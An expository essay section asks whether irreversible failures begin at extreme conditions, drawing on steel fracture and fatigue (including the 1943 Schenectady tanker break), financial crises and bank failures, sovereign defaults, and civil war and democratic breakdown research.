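The driver here is stress, the force on a piece of material divided by the area that carries it, measured in megapascals (MPa). A 10-kilogram weight hanging from a wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre produces a stress of about 100 MPa. A change counts as irreversible if it remains after the load is gone and can be undone only by repairing or replacing the part. A stress counts as extreme if it is among the highest 5% that the part has carried in service. An overload is a stress greater than undamaged material can withstand,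 which in most structures is far above the cut-off for extreme stress.

### Stretching past the yield point

A steel bar one metre long stretches by about half a millimetre under a stress of 100 MPa and returns to its original length when the load is removed, which engineers call elastic deformation. Above the yield stress, about 230 MPa for ordinary ship steel, the deformation becomes plastic: layers of atoms slide past each other and don't slide back when the load is removed. A bar stretched by a centimetre springs back by a little over a millimetre and stays nearly nine millimetres longer.

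Plastic deformation also makes the metal harder to stretch again. Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958), in *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, found that stretching a steel plate considerably raised its yield point in the direction of the stretch. A bar that has yielded once will therefore stretch permanently again only when the load passes roughly its previous maximum. Of the systems described so far, yielding metal best fits the idea that irreversible changes begin at extremes.

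However, metals can break at stresses too low to make them yield if they contain a crack, are loaded and unloaded many times, or stay hot under load for long enough.

### How long a crack can get

A crack can't carry any load, so stress concentrates at its tips. For a crack through a wide plate, engineers measure how severe this is with the stress intensity factor:

> K = σ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the plate far from the crack, and *a* is half the crack's length. *A Comparative Review of Fatigue Modeling Approaches in Metals* (2026) gives a general version with a correction factor for other shapes. When K reaches a limit called the material's fracture toughness, the crack suddenly spreads.

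For a steel with a toughness of 50 MPa√m, the critical half-length is (50/σ)²/π metres, with σ in MPa. (The unit of toughness comes from multiplying a stress by the square root of a length in metres.) That is about 80 mm at 100 MPa and about 9 mm at 300 MPa, assuming the steel does not yield at that stress. Tripling the stress cuts the critical crack length to a ninth.

But a plate under a constant 100 MPa will also break if the half-length of its crack grows from 70 to 80 mm. Cold can also cause a break by making the steel less tough. If the toughness fell to 25 MPa√m, the critical half-length at 100 MPa would be 20 mm, so a plate with a crack of half-length 30 mm could hold in summer and break in winter under the same load.

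### A ship that broke at its dock

On the night of 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two at its shipyard's dock in Portland, Oregon, a few days after its sea trials. The water was still and the air was about −3°C, according to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the British welding research organisation TWI. The deck and sides cracked through with a bang heard a mile away, and only the bottom plating held.

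At first people suspected an unusual load. Grey River Argus' *New U.S. Tanker* (1943), a newspaper report published four days later, gives only one plausible theory, that a flood had piled up sand under the dock and the keel had broken on it as the tide went out. Investigators later calculated that the stress in the deck was only 68 MPa, less than a third of the yield stress of ordinary ship steel. They traced the crack to a defective weld at a point where the ship's design concentrated stress. The deck had presumably carried larger stresses during the sea trials, and −3°C is not unusual for a ship that crosses oceans in winter.

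Of 4,694 welded merchant ships from America's Second World War building programme, 970 developed fractures. The official investigation blamed notches in steel that was notch-sensitive at the ships' operating temperatures. The University of Cambridge's *Fracture* adds that a welded hull lacks the plate edges that stop cracks in a riveted one. It also reports that design changes cut the fracture rate among Liberty ships, the programme's standard cargo vessels, from about 30% to 5%. These changes did not make the sea calmer, so most of the earlier fractures probably depended more on the condition of the ships than on exceptional loads.

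Workers repaired the *Schenectady*, and it entered service in April 1943, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *SS Schenectady*. The break was irreversible only in the sense that it would not undo itself without repair.

### Damaging the steel first

For years researchers couldn't reproduce such breaks in the laboratory. When they pulled on cold steel plates with long, sharp cracks, the plates generally yielded before they broke. Mylonas and colleagues succeeded by damaging the plates first. They cut notches into the sides of plates 25 cm square and squeezed the plates until the metal at the notches deformed plastically. Then they cooled the plates and pulled on them. The weakest one broke at 36% of its original yield stress.

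*Notch Brittleness After Prestraining* (Mylonas and Kobayashi, 1969) describes later tests at −27°C in which plates that had been compressed enough broke at about 30% of yield. That is close to the figure for the *Schenectady*'s deck, although the plates were much colder than the ship. Plates compressed by less than about 3.5% across the notch rarely or never broke at low stress. Those compressed by about 3.5 to 5% regularly broke at around 70% of yield. With slightly more compression, cracks appeared at 9 to 20% of yield, but they often stopped, and the plate then withstood a much higher load before it broke.

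Whether these tests support clustering at extremes depends on when the change began. The final pull was moderate, but the earlier squeeze had taken the metal past its yield point. A record of loads that started after the squeeze would show only a moderate load before the break. But building a ship can strain steel as much as the squeeze did. Mylonas and Kobayashi found that notched bars compressed by 5% at room temperature could stretch at most a quarter as far before breaking as uncompressed bars. Compressing them half as much at about 290°C did even more damage, and metal near a weld can easily reach that temperature.

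### Loads that repeat

In fatigue, a crack grows a little each time a load is applied and removed, even if no single load is large enough to break the part. After a Comet airliner broke up in flight in 1954, engineers put the fuselage of an identical aircraft in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly for five months. The test confirmed that fatigue was the cause, according to Aerospace Testing International.

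To measure fatigue, researchers load many samples back and forth, each at a different stress, and record how many cycles each one survives. The result is a stress-life curve. To follow a single crack, they use the Paris law, which Kujawski and Vasudevan (2024), in *Anomalies in Long-Crack Propagation at Low ΔK in Some Engineering Alloys*, give as

> da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

The left side is how much the crack grows per cycle, ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in each cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants for the material. ΔK is proportional to the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle. If *m* is 3, halving the stress range makes a crack of any given length grow an eighth as fast, so the crack takes eight times as many cycles to reach a given size.

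The real gain is slightly larger, because a part under less stress can tolerate a longer crack. Suppose a crack in the steel with a toughness of 50 starts with a half-length of 1 mm, and the stress repeatedly rises from zero to 200 MPa. Halving the stress multiplies the part's life by about nine. At 200 MPa, nearly two-thirds of the part's life passes before the half-length reaches 4 mm, while the crack is still hard to find.

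To add up the damage from different loads, engineers commonly use Miner's rule, which divides the number of cycles at each stress by the number that would break the part. This is the same calculation as exposure times risk rate. Suppose 95% of the cycles on a weld have a stress range of 40 MPa and 5% have a range of 80 MPa. Each large cycle does eight times as much damage as a small one, but there are 19 small ones for every large one, so the large ones do only 30% of the damage. To do half of it, they would need about 2.7 times the stress range of the small ones. (Miner's rule is only approximate, partly because it ignores the order in which the loads arrive.)

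### Is there a safe stress?

That answer holds only if small loads do damage. If the weld could withstand 40 MPa indefinitely, the large loads would do all the damage, and fatigue would cluster at extremes.

Engineers have long assumed that steel has a fatigue limit. *Intrinsic Fatigue Limit and the Minimum Fatigue Crack Growth Threshold* explains it as the stress below which tiny cracks can form but can't keep growing. As evidence from parts in use, Phillips and Low report in *Research and Failures of Metals in Service* that parts with many years of good service sometimes turn out to have cracks that have apparently been there for a long time.

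However, most fatigue tests used to stop at 10 to 100 million cycles. *Ultrasonic Fatigue Testing of Structural Steel S275JR+AR* reports that mining machinery designed with high safety factors and an assumed fatigue limit still develops cracks after more than 100 million cycles. A machine that shakes a sample 15 times a second takes about eight days to reach 10 million cycles. In *Fatigue-Limit Assessment via Infrared Thermography for a High-Strength Steel*, two samples took 58 days to reach 400 million cycles, and neither broke. Ultrasonic machines can reach a billion cycles in about 14 hours, but shaking structural steel that fast can make it seem stronger than it is.

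High-strength steels show no clear limit in these longer tests. Jeddi and Palin-Luc (2018), in *A review about the effects of structural and operational factors*, report that these steels can withstand 50 to 200 MPa less stress at a billion cycles than at a million. At low stresses, the cracks usually start at impurities inside the metal instead of at its surface. The strength of one high-strength steel made free of impurities did level off, as does the strength of some weaker steels. But Jeddi and Palin-Luc warn that nobody can guarantee even these steels would survive 100 billion cycles.

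Engineers also use different assumptions for welds. eFatigue, an engineering website, gives an exponent of 3 up to 10 million cycles and 22 beyond that. The ship guidelines in *On the risk of fatigue failure of structural elements* (2023) raise the exponent only to 5. The table shows the effect of this difference for a weld under half the stress range that would break it in 10 million cycles.

| Assumption about low stresses | Cycles to failure | Time, at one wave every 10 seconds |
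|---|---|---|
| Exponent stays at 3 | 80 million | 25 years |
| Exponent rises to 5 | 320 million | 100 years |
| Exponent rises to 22 | 42 trillion | 13 million years |
| True fatigue limit | Never fails | Never fails |

Even a true limit may not protect a part that sometimes carries larger loads. Engineers usually assume that a crack doesn't grow when the stress intensity range, ΔK, is below a threshold. If the threshold is 5 MPa√m, a stress range of 40 MPa can't extend a crack with a half-length below 5 mm, but a range of 80 MPa can extend one of 1.3 mm. A series of large loads could therefore lengthen a small crack to 5 mm, after which ordinary loads would keep it growing. However, Kujawski and Vasudevan describe titanium alloys in which small vibrations below the threshold can extend a crack if the peak load is high enough.

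A hot metal part under a steady load slowly stretches, a process called creep, and may eventually break. The load and temperature when it breaks can be the same as they were for thousands of hours before. The heat is necessary, but it is a normal working condition for a turbine blade.

### What breaks in practice

Many engineers blame most failures on fatigue. IEEE's *Fatigue* attributes 50 to 90% of structural failures in metal to it, and Sachs's *Fatigue Failures* attributes at least 80% of mechanical failures to it. A 2002 survey by Findlay and Harrison, reprinted in James (2014), gives lower figures.

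| Cause | Engineering structures | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 25% | 55% |
| Corrosion | 29% | 16% |
| Brittle fracture | 16% | none listed |
| Overload | 11% | 14% |
| Creep | 3% | none listed |
| Other, including wear and combined causes | 16% | 15% |

DNV's *Tubes and piping are the most failure-prone components* reports similar results from more than 1,000 cases in shipping and the oil and gas industry, with fatigue in 30% and corrosion in 19%.

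Overload accounts for a small share of failures in both columns, but the survey may undercount it. Phillips and Low, who worked at Britain's National Engineering Laboratory, noted in 1959 that research establishments seldom see obvious failures such as simple overloading. People don't need a metallurgist to explain those. Still, if overload caused half of the failures in structures, the survey must have missed about seven in eight overload failures, assuming it missed no others. That seems unlikely, especially for aircraft, because investigators examine aircraft accidents closely.

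Surveys of failures can also undercount fatigue, because mechanics repair many cracks before the parts fail. *Fatigue of aerospace materials* describes a study of the fuselages of 71 Boeing 747s in which fatigue cracks accounted for 58% of repairs.

A bigger problem is that these categories describe how a part broke but not how large the load was. IEEE defines brittle fracture as the result of a single overload, which doesn't fit the *Schenectady*. If every brittle fracture involved an overload, the overload share for structures would rise from 11% to 27%. Some fatigue also involves stresses above yield, which can break a part within a few hundred to ten thousand cycles. The survey is good evidence that most failures are not simple overloads, but it can't show how many began at loads in the top 5%.

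### What safety margins leave behind

Overload is rare in these surveys partly because engineers design against it. A margin that nearly eliminates overload may only delay fatigue.

Suppose the largest load on a part each year follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 15. The part can carry 115 units, and fatigue would break it after ten years. It has a 16% chance of being overloaded each year, so about four in five such parts break from overload before fatigue can break them. Doubling the part's thickness raises its capacity to 230 units, nearly nine standard deviations above the average load, so overload practically never happens. It also halves the stress, so fatigue takes about 80 years if fatigue life is inversely proportional to the cube of the stress. In a survey, most of the thin parts that failed would have broken from overload and practically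 all of the thick ones from fatigue, even though the steel and the loads were the same.

Using stronger steel can increase the risk of fatigue relative to overload. *Fatigue design rules for welded structures* (2000) explains that stronger steel doesn't improve the fatigue strength of welded joints, because cracks grow at about the same rate in strong and weak steel. If a designer uses steel twice as strong and halves the thickness to save weight, the margin against overload stays the same, but the stress doubles and cracks grow eight times as fast.

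Choosing a safety margin is also harder for fatigue. Phillips and Low describe an aircraft joint in which the pin rubbed against its hole. The joint's fatigue strength was less than a twentieth of what the metal alone would have had, so a safety factor of two or three would not have been enough. Mechanics had to replace the joint every 100 or 200 hours of flying.

Overload's 11% share of failures therefore depends on engineers' choices as well as on how metals behave. Stresses above yield are much more dangerous than ordinary ones, and overload would cause a larger share of failures if engineers stopped leaving safety margins. But most structures already spend nearly all their time well below yield, so a rule that only kept stress below yield would prevent few of the failures in the survey.

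## Do financial crises start from extreme debt and prices?

Like a steel part, a bank has a safety margin. If it holds cash and loans worth 100 and owes its depositors 90, it can lose up to 10 and still repay everyone. In a financial crisis, many banks use up that margin at about the same time, or their depositors fear that they have. A common explanation is that people borrowed heavily for several years to buy shares or houses at rising prices, and many of them couldn't repay when prices fell.

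The drivers in this section are debt and asset prices. Banks may close permanently, and economic output may never return to its earlier path. A change counts as irreversible if it lasts at least ten years after debt growth and asset prices return to ordinary values, despite the usual government spending on recovery. "Extreme" means the highest 5% of past values, but most of the studies use their own cut-offs.

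### How lasting is the loss?

An economy that shrinks and then resumes its old rate of growth stays below its earlier path. *Growth Dynamics* (Cerra and Saxena, 2008) found that this usually happens after financial crises, with no significant rebound. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) found that, in a sample of 190 countries, output stayed about 10% lower after a banking crisis, 5% lower after a balance of payments crisis (in which a country runs short of foreign money) and 15% lower after both. Countries vary a great deal, though. Mexico recovered quickly from its 1994 crisis and overtook its old trend, while Japan fell further behind.

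The estimates depend on what the economy would have done without the crisis. If a boom had raised output above a sustainable level, part of the later shortfall is only the end of the boom. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), but Cerra and Saxena find that growth is not typically high before crises. Greenwood and colleagues also cite a review by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. Across studies that allow for permanent effects, the review found an average cost of 145% of one year's output per crisis. At the discount rate those studies usually use, that is equivalent to a permanent loss of about 7% of annual output.

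Cerra and Saxena also found that all types of recession leave permanent losses, even those that follow small policy mistakes. If an ordinary recession does a fifth as much lasting damage as a banking crisis, ordinary recessions do more total damage once they are more than five times as common. So even if every financial crisis began at an extreme, much of the permanent loss of output might come from recessions that did not.

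### Credit booms

Greenwood and colleagues studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. For each country and year, they measured how much private debt had grown over the previous three years relative to GDP (a country's yearly output), and how much asset prices had risen after inflation. They called it a "red zone" when both had grown fast. A country was in the business red zone if its business debt growth was in the top fifth of the sample (more than about 9% of GDP) and its share price growth was in the top third (more than about 30%). For the household red zone, the cut-offs were growth of 7.6% of GDP in household debt and about 13.5% in house prices.

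A crisis began within three years in 45% of business red-zone cases and 37% of household ones, compared with about 7% in normal times. Rapid growth in debt or prices alone was less dangerous. The crisis rate was about 19% when business debt had grown fast but share prices had not, and 11% when share prices had soared but debt growth was middling.

This helps explain why earlier estimates looked weaker. Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, used data from 1870 to 2008 and found that credit growth is a powerful predictor of crises. But a one-standard-deviation rise in credit growth increased the probability of a crisis over the next five years by only 2.8 percentage points. If risk rises steeply only when debt and prices boom together, a straight line fitted to all years understates the risk during those booms.

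The counts that Greenwood and colleagues report also let readers calculate how much of the time a country had recently been in the red zone, and what share of crises began in those years.

| Signal at any time in the previous three years | Share of all years | Share of crises |
|---|---|---|
| Both red zones in the same year | 3% | 16% |
| Business red zone | 12% | 40% |
| Household red zone | 17% | 48% |
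| Either red zone | 23% | 64% |
| A looser "yellow zone" for either sector | 60% | 82% |

Crises cluster at extremes in the strong sense if the 23% of years that follow either red zone count as extreme, because 32 of the 50 crises began in those years. With a cut-off closer to 5% of years, they cluster only in the weak sense. The strictest signal covers 3% of years and 16% of crises, but the 16% is based on only seven crises. When Greenwood and colleagues raised the cut-offs for business debt and share prices until a crisis followed 80% of the signals, signals preceded only 20% of crises.

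The two red zones together missed 18 crises. In nine of these, debt and prices had grown fast enough for the yellow zone. Seven of the other nine came soon after an earlier crisis, such as Japan's in 1997 and Portugal's in 2014. Perhaps the first crisis had weakened the banks so much that ordinary conditions could cause a second, as an ordinary load can break cracked steel.

Some crises followed booms in other countries. Germany was far from a red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the sample were in one, and Germany had a crisis in 2008. A researcher who looked only at German debt and prices would have concluded that this crisis began in ordinary conditions.

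Data from only the year a crisis began could miss the boom before it. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. On average, the business signal first appeared 2.9 years before a crisis.

More than half of the business red-zone cases (41 of 75) were false alarms, and growth after them was close to normal. Richter, Schularick and Wachtel point out that some credit booms respond to real improvements in the economy. The cut-offs also rely on hindsight, because they come from the whole period, including years after each prediction. When Greenwood and colleagues used only information available at the time, the signal was a little weaker but still useful. The business red zone raised the probability of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points instead of 38, and the household red zone raised it by 24 instead of 30.

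The red zone depends on how fast debt and prices have grown, not on how high they are, so a country with little debt can enter it and a heavily indebted one can stay out for decades. In this respect, credit booms resemble rate-induced tipping, in which how fast the driver changes matters more than its level.

### Which banks fail?

Researchers have far more data on individual banks than on national crises. For *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) assembled the balance sheets of about 37,000 American banks from 1863 to 2024, of which more than 5,000 failed. They count a bank as failed once the authorities appoint a receiver to take it over, although a few such banks later reopened. They ranked the banks by two signs of weakness, poor profits and heavy reliance on expensive funding in place of ordinary deposits. A bank in the worst 5% on both measures had a more than 25% chance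 of failing within three years, 10 to 25 times the average.

Few banks are that weak on both measures, so this steep increase in risk doesn't show that most failures happen at such banks. If 1% of banks were that weak, they would account for 10 to 25% of failures.

Using a bank's weakness as evidence about drivers is also a problem, because profits and equity are part of the bank's own state. In the modern data, the share of loans in trouble typically rose by 10 percentage points in the five years before a failure, and equity fell by 8% of assets. A bank that has lost most of its equity has nearly failed already, just as a patient with a core temperature of 40°C has already lost control of body temperature. The earlier growth of failing banks is better evidence about drivers. Correia and colleagues report that these banks tended to grow rapidly and then shrink in the decade before they failed.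 Losses often followed a period of fast lending.

### A run on a sound bank

A bank can also fail because its depositors expect it to. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of such bank runs in 1983, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explains it with an example. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in projects that pay $2 per dollar if completed, but only $1 if stopped early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides whatever is left at the end among the rest.

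- If 25 people withdraw early, the bank stops $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, and the 75 people who waited get $1.81 each.
- If 60 withdraw, the bank has to stop $76.80 worth of projects. The remaining $23.20 grows to $46.40, and the 40 people who waited get $1.16 each, less than if they had withdrawn.
- If everyone tries to withdraw, the money runs out after 78 people, and the others get almost nothing.

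Someone who doesn't need the money early should wait if they expect fewer than just over 56 withdrawals, and withdraw immediately if they expect more. Either expectation comes true if all the depositors share it. The projects are equally good in both cases, so a bank can fail even when its investments are ordinary. But a slight worry is not enough to cause a run, because depositors' expectations have to rise from 25 withdrawals to more than 56. Diamond thinks a newspaper story could raise them that far even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it.

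Whether a run can bring down a solvent bank depends partly on how much value closing the bank would destroy. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) sets out a simple model of this. In an invented example, a bank has 10 in cash and 90 in loans, owes its depositors 90, and would lose a tenth of the value of its loans if it were closed.

- If the loans will pay back less than 89% of the amount lent, including interest, the bank is insolvent and will fail whether or not there is a run.
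- If they will pay back more than 99%, depositors would get all their money back even if the bank closed, so they have no reason to run.
- In between, the bank survives if its depositors stay and fails if they all leave.

If closure destroyed a fifth of the loans' value, the upper limit would rise from 99% to 111%. Even a bank with profitable loans could then fail because of a run.

Economists have long disagreed about how often runs bring down solvent banks. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that this happened to many of the about 9,000 American banks that failed in the Great Depression. Friedman called one of them, the Bank of the United States, a "perfectly good bank". But Correia and colleagues cite later historians who found that it had made unusually large property loans in a falling market and used fraud to hide its weakness. Bank examiners knew about these problems well before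 it failed in December 1930.

The broader record also suggests that most banks that failed in runs were already insolvent. Before the United States introduced federal deposit insurance in the 1930s, receivers recovered an average of only 52% of the stated value of a failed bank's assets. Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks accounted for less than 8% of failures if closure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed a fifth. Strong banks usually survived runs because other banks lent to them, their owners put in more money, or they suspended withdrawals until the panic passed.

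Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash for under 2% of the failures they classified, but they did not classify those of 1932 and 1933, the worst years of the Depression. The early data cover only national banks, which held less than half of the market by the 1930s. Runs can also damage an economy without closing banks permanently. Still, the fragility that Diamond and Dybvig described seems to explain only a minority of failures.

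Modern data would be a poor test because insured depositors have little reason to run. Deposits fell by an average of 13% just before a bank failed in the period without deposit insurance, and by only 2% after insurance began. Deposit insurance changed which kinds of failure appear in the data, as safety margins do for steel.

### Countries that default with ordinary debts

Governments provide a better example of failure at moderate values. *Debt Intolerance* (Reinhart, Rogoff and Savastano, 2003) lists the defaults and restructurings of middle-income countries from 1970 to 2001. (In a restructuring, creditors accept worse terms, which amounts to a partial default.) For each one, the paper gives the country's external debt (what its government, firms and people owed to foreigners) as a percentage of gross national product (GNP), which is similar to GDP.

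| External debt | Share of defaults and restructurings |
|---|---|
| Below 40% of GNP | 13% |
| 41–60% | 40% |
| 61–80% | 13% |
| 81–100% | 20% |
| Above 100% | 13% |

More than half of the cases happened when debt was below 60% of GNP. Mexico defaulted in 1982 at 47%, and Argentina in 2001 at 53%. Malaysia averaged 40% between 1970 and 2000 and has never defaulted. Canada's government debt averaged 69% in the same period and Italy's 82%, also without an external default. These last two figures count all government debt, not only what the country owed abroad.

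Reinhart and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call debt intolerance. Some countries get into trouble at levels of debt that others manage easily, and the best way to tell which ones is by their history. Spain defaulted 13 times between 1500 and 1900, and Venezuela nine times between 1824 and 1999. A default can damage a country's banks and its ability to collect taxes, which makes the next default more likely. For the most vulnerable countries, the safe level of external debt may be only 15 to 20% of GNP. A country can need decades of reliable repayment to regain lenders' trust, so a default can meet the definition of irreversible even after the country has settled with its creditors.

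High debt is still more dangerous than low debt. Among emerging economies that never defaulted, more than half of the yearly debt figures were below 35% of GNP, whereas only 13% of defaults happened below 40%. But the table of defaults can't show how likely default is at each debt level, because it omits the years in which countries carried that much debt without defaulting.

The defaults look somewhat less ordinary when each country is compared with its own past. Mexico's 47% was unremarkable by world standards but above its 1970–2000 average of 38%. Reinhart and colleagues give both figures for 11 of the defaults, and the debt was above the country's average in all but two, Chile in 1972 and Turkey in 1978. But being above average is a much weaker condition than being in the top 5%, and a crisis can itself raise the ratio. If a country owes foreigners 40% of GNP in dollars and its currency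 loses a third of its real value, the debt becomes 60% of GNP without any new borrowing. The ratios in the table are from the end of the year of default, so many of these countries probably had lower ratios when their troubles began.

### The 90% threshold

The best-known threshold for government debt is a reason to be cautious about cut-offs drawn from pooled data. In 2010, Reinhart and Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average, while those with less debt had grown by around 3% or more. Politicians in several countries cited the figure to support spending cuts.

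The economists Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin rechecked the calculation in 2013. They found a spreadsheet error, missing data and a questionable averaging method that gave one bad year in New Zealand as much weight as 19 years in Britain. They calculated that the high-debt economies had grown by 2.2% a year. Growth was still somewhat slower at high debt, but it did not drop suddenly at 90%. The averages also did not show whether debt had slowed growth or slow growth had raised debt.

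Even without such errors, a single cut-off can mislead when countries differ. Greenwood and colleagues apply the same limits to all 42 countries, so a rise in business debt of 9% of GDP counts as high whether it happens every decade in a country or has never happened there before. In 2003 work on defaults, Reinhart and colleagues used a pooled threshold of 35% of GNP only as a rough guide, then estimated separate limits for individual countries.

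## Do states and democracies collapse from extreme conditions?

Many governments have defaulted with ordinary levels of debt. A well-known study, *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2001), found that civil wars between 1816 and 1992 were most common away from the extremes, in countries with governments between democracy and autocracy. Firm democracies and harsh autocracies both had few civil wars.

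Here, a political change counts as irreversible if it lasts at least ten years after the conditions that caused it have ended, despite ordinary efforts to undo it. Civil war deaths always count as irreversible. For incomes and the ages of states, "extreme" still means the outermost 5%. For types of government, it has to mean the ends of the scale, which are not rare because many countries score at or near them.

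### Halfway between autocracy and democracy

Hegre and colleagues combined a list of civil wars with the Polity index, which rates each country's government every year on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy. They concluded that regimes in the middle of the scale were the most prone to civil war even after they had had time to settle, and that the risk therefore did not come only from countries passing through the middle while their governments were changing. *Changing lanes or stuck in the middle* puts more weight on recent change and links the higher risk to the period soon after a transition. If that is right, the risk partly resembles rate-induced tipping.

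In *The effect of political regime on civil war*, Vreeland (2008) objected that the index partly measures what it is supposed to predict. Some of its components have a "factional" category for countries where political competition is intense, hostile and often violent, which can include countries with rival governments or even civil war. Countries in that category tend to score in the middle of the scale. When Vreeland removed those components, the link between the middle of the scale and civil war disappeared.

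In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) kept the factional category but replaced the 21-point scale with five types of government, based on how countries choose their leaders and how freely people can compete for power. They compared 117 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years, using data from two years before each outbreak. The table shows each type's odds of an outbreak relative to those of a full autocracy such as North Korea, with the other variables in the model held equal.

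| Type of government | Civil war | Sudden loss of democracy or state authority |
|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | 7 | 17 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 2.7 (not significant) | 13 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 29 | 157 |
| Full democracy | 1.7 (not significant) | 3.5 (not significant) |

The figure of 29 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 118, but even 7 would be a large effect. Goldstone and colleagues responded to Vreeland by adding separate measures of protest and political violence to the model. The odds hardly changed, so the researchers attribute the danger to winner-take-all politics between polarised camps, as in Venezuela in the early 2000s, and not to violence that had already begun.

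That reply is reasonable, but the table also partly supports Vreeland. Partial democracies without factionalism were not clearly more prone to civil war than full autocracies, so being halfway along the scale doesn't seem to be enough to raise the risk. Full autocracies look safe in the right-hand column partly because most of the events it covers are falls of at least six points on the Polity scale within three years, and a country already near the bottom can't fall that far.

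After later work on the original finding, it is fairly safe to say that established democracies have few civil wars, but much less safe to say that harsh autocracies are at lower risk than the regimes in between. A review by Brookings (2017) reports that the low risk in strong democracies appears in several data sets, while the evidence that risk peaks in the middle regimes is less conclusive. *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* also notes that researchers have challenged most findings of this kind because of their data and their very broad measures of democracy.

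### What the forecasts can show

Goldstone and colleagues' model uses only four variables: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates severely against a minority. It correctly classified about 80% of the outbreaks and 82% of the stable cases.

That accuracy is impressive for four variables, but most of the model's warnings would be false because outbreaks are rare. They happened in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year). If the same accuracy held for all countries, 10,000 country-years would contain 190 outbreaks. The model would flag about 153 of them along with nearly 1,800 stable cases, so only about one warning in 13 would be correct.

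The neighbourhood variable shows clustering in the weak sense. Countries with conflicts in four or more neighbours had 22 times the odds of an outbreak, but they accounted for only 11 of the 117 outbreaks. Infant mortality matters even within its ordinary range. A country at the 75th percentile had nearly seven times the outbreak odds of a country at the 25th.

On a score that combines all four variables, though, most instability does begin at extremes. By the rates that Goldstone and colleagues report, the fifth of their sample with the highest scores contained about 59% of the outbreaks and only 7% of the stable cases. But the researchers had tried many variables and kept the ones that best separated outbreaks from stability, so outbreaks were bound to get high scores in the data they used. Such a score could be useful for preventing civil wars, but it isn't independent evidence that they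 begin in extreme conditions.

### Poor democracies and rich ones

Democracies are most at risk at the low end of the income scale. In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990, leaving out six that got at least half of their income from oil. They measured income per person in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in local prices.

| Income per person | Years of democracy observed | Breakdowns | Yearly risk that a democracy breaks down | Yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy |
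|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| $4,001–7,000 | 341 | 4 | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |

At a risk of 12.5% a year, a democracy would last eight years on average. The richest democracy to break down was Argentina, where income was $6,055 in 1975, the year before a military coup. The zero in the bottom row is unlikely to be luck. If the true risk had been 0.5% a year, the chance of 619 years without a breakdown would have been less than 5%. (This treats each year as a separate trial, although many of the years come from the same few countries.)

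Even so, breakdowns cluster at extreme poverty only in the weak sense. The poorest group accounts for 23% of the breakdowns and 4.5% of the years of democracy, which is close to the 5% cut-off. Most breakdowns happened in countries that were poor, but not unusually poor for a democracy. An income below $1,000 was not rare in the world as a whole, since about a quarter of all country-years in the data were that poor.

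Dictatorships were most likely to give way to democracy at middle incomes, between about $4,000 and $7,000, and least likely in the poorest countries. The risk of collapse can therefore peak at one end of the income range for democracies and in the middle for dictatorships. A democracy can also be in danger without any change in income, because one that stays at $900 keeps its one-in-eight risk every year.

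The income ceiling probably no longer holds. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that rates political institutions, describes Türkiye as trapped in authoritarianism, and Türkiye was already richer than Argentina had been in 1975. The institute had also stopped classing Hungary as a democracy by 2020, when Hungary's income, adjusted for inflation, was roughly twice Argentina's 1975 level. Both cases depend on where one draws the line between democracy and dictatorship. Przeworski and Limongi sorted every regime into one or the other, and a country whose government still holds elections but has tilted them heavily in its own favour is hard to place. High income still seems to give a lot of protection against military coups, but less against elected leaders who dismantle democracy from inside.

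### How often does democracy come back?

V-Dem's 2025 brief on democratic decline describes that second route as the usual one today. Elected leaders gradually concentrate power while keeping a legal façade, typically starting with the media and civil society groups. A leader who takes over a broadcaster one year and a court the next may do nothing in any single year that looks extreme in the country's records.

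The brief counts 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. About 80% ended in breakdown, meaning the country became an autocracy, with or without elections. Of the 64 episodes since 1994, 49 have a known outcome, and democracy broke down in 41 of those (84%). If it survived in all of the other 15, the rate would be 64%.

These rates would also be lower if V-Dem counted small setbacks that stopped early. The political scientist Robert Kaufman (2025) stresses that many more countries have become less democratic than have lost their democracy outright. He also cites research showing that liberal democracies fell from 24% to 19% of countries after 2010, while the share of democracies of all kinds stayed near its record high.

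Democratic breakdown is often reversible. Democracy broke down and then returned in 46% of the 99 episodes that began in democracies, or more than half of the breakdowns. In most of these cases, the decline stopped and reversed within about five years of its start. So perhaps a third of the declines that begin in democracies lead to a loss that could meet the ten-year definition of irreversible. Nord, who works at V-Dem, also includes declines that began in autocracies and counts 102 reversals in 198 episodes.

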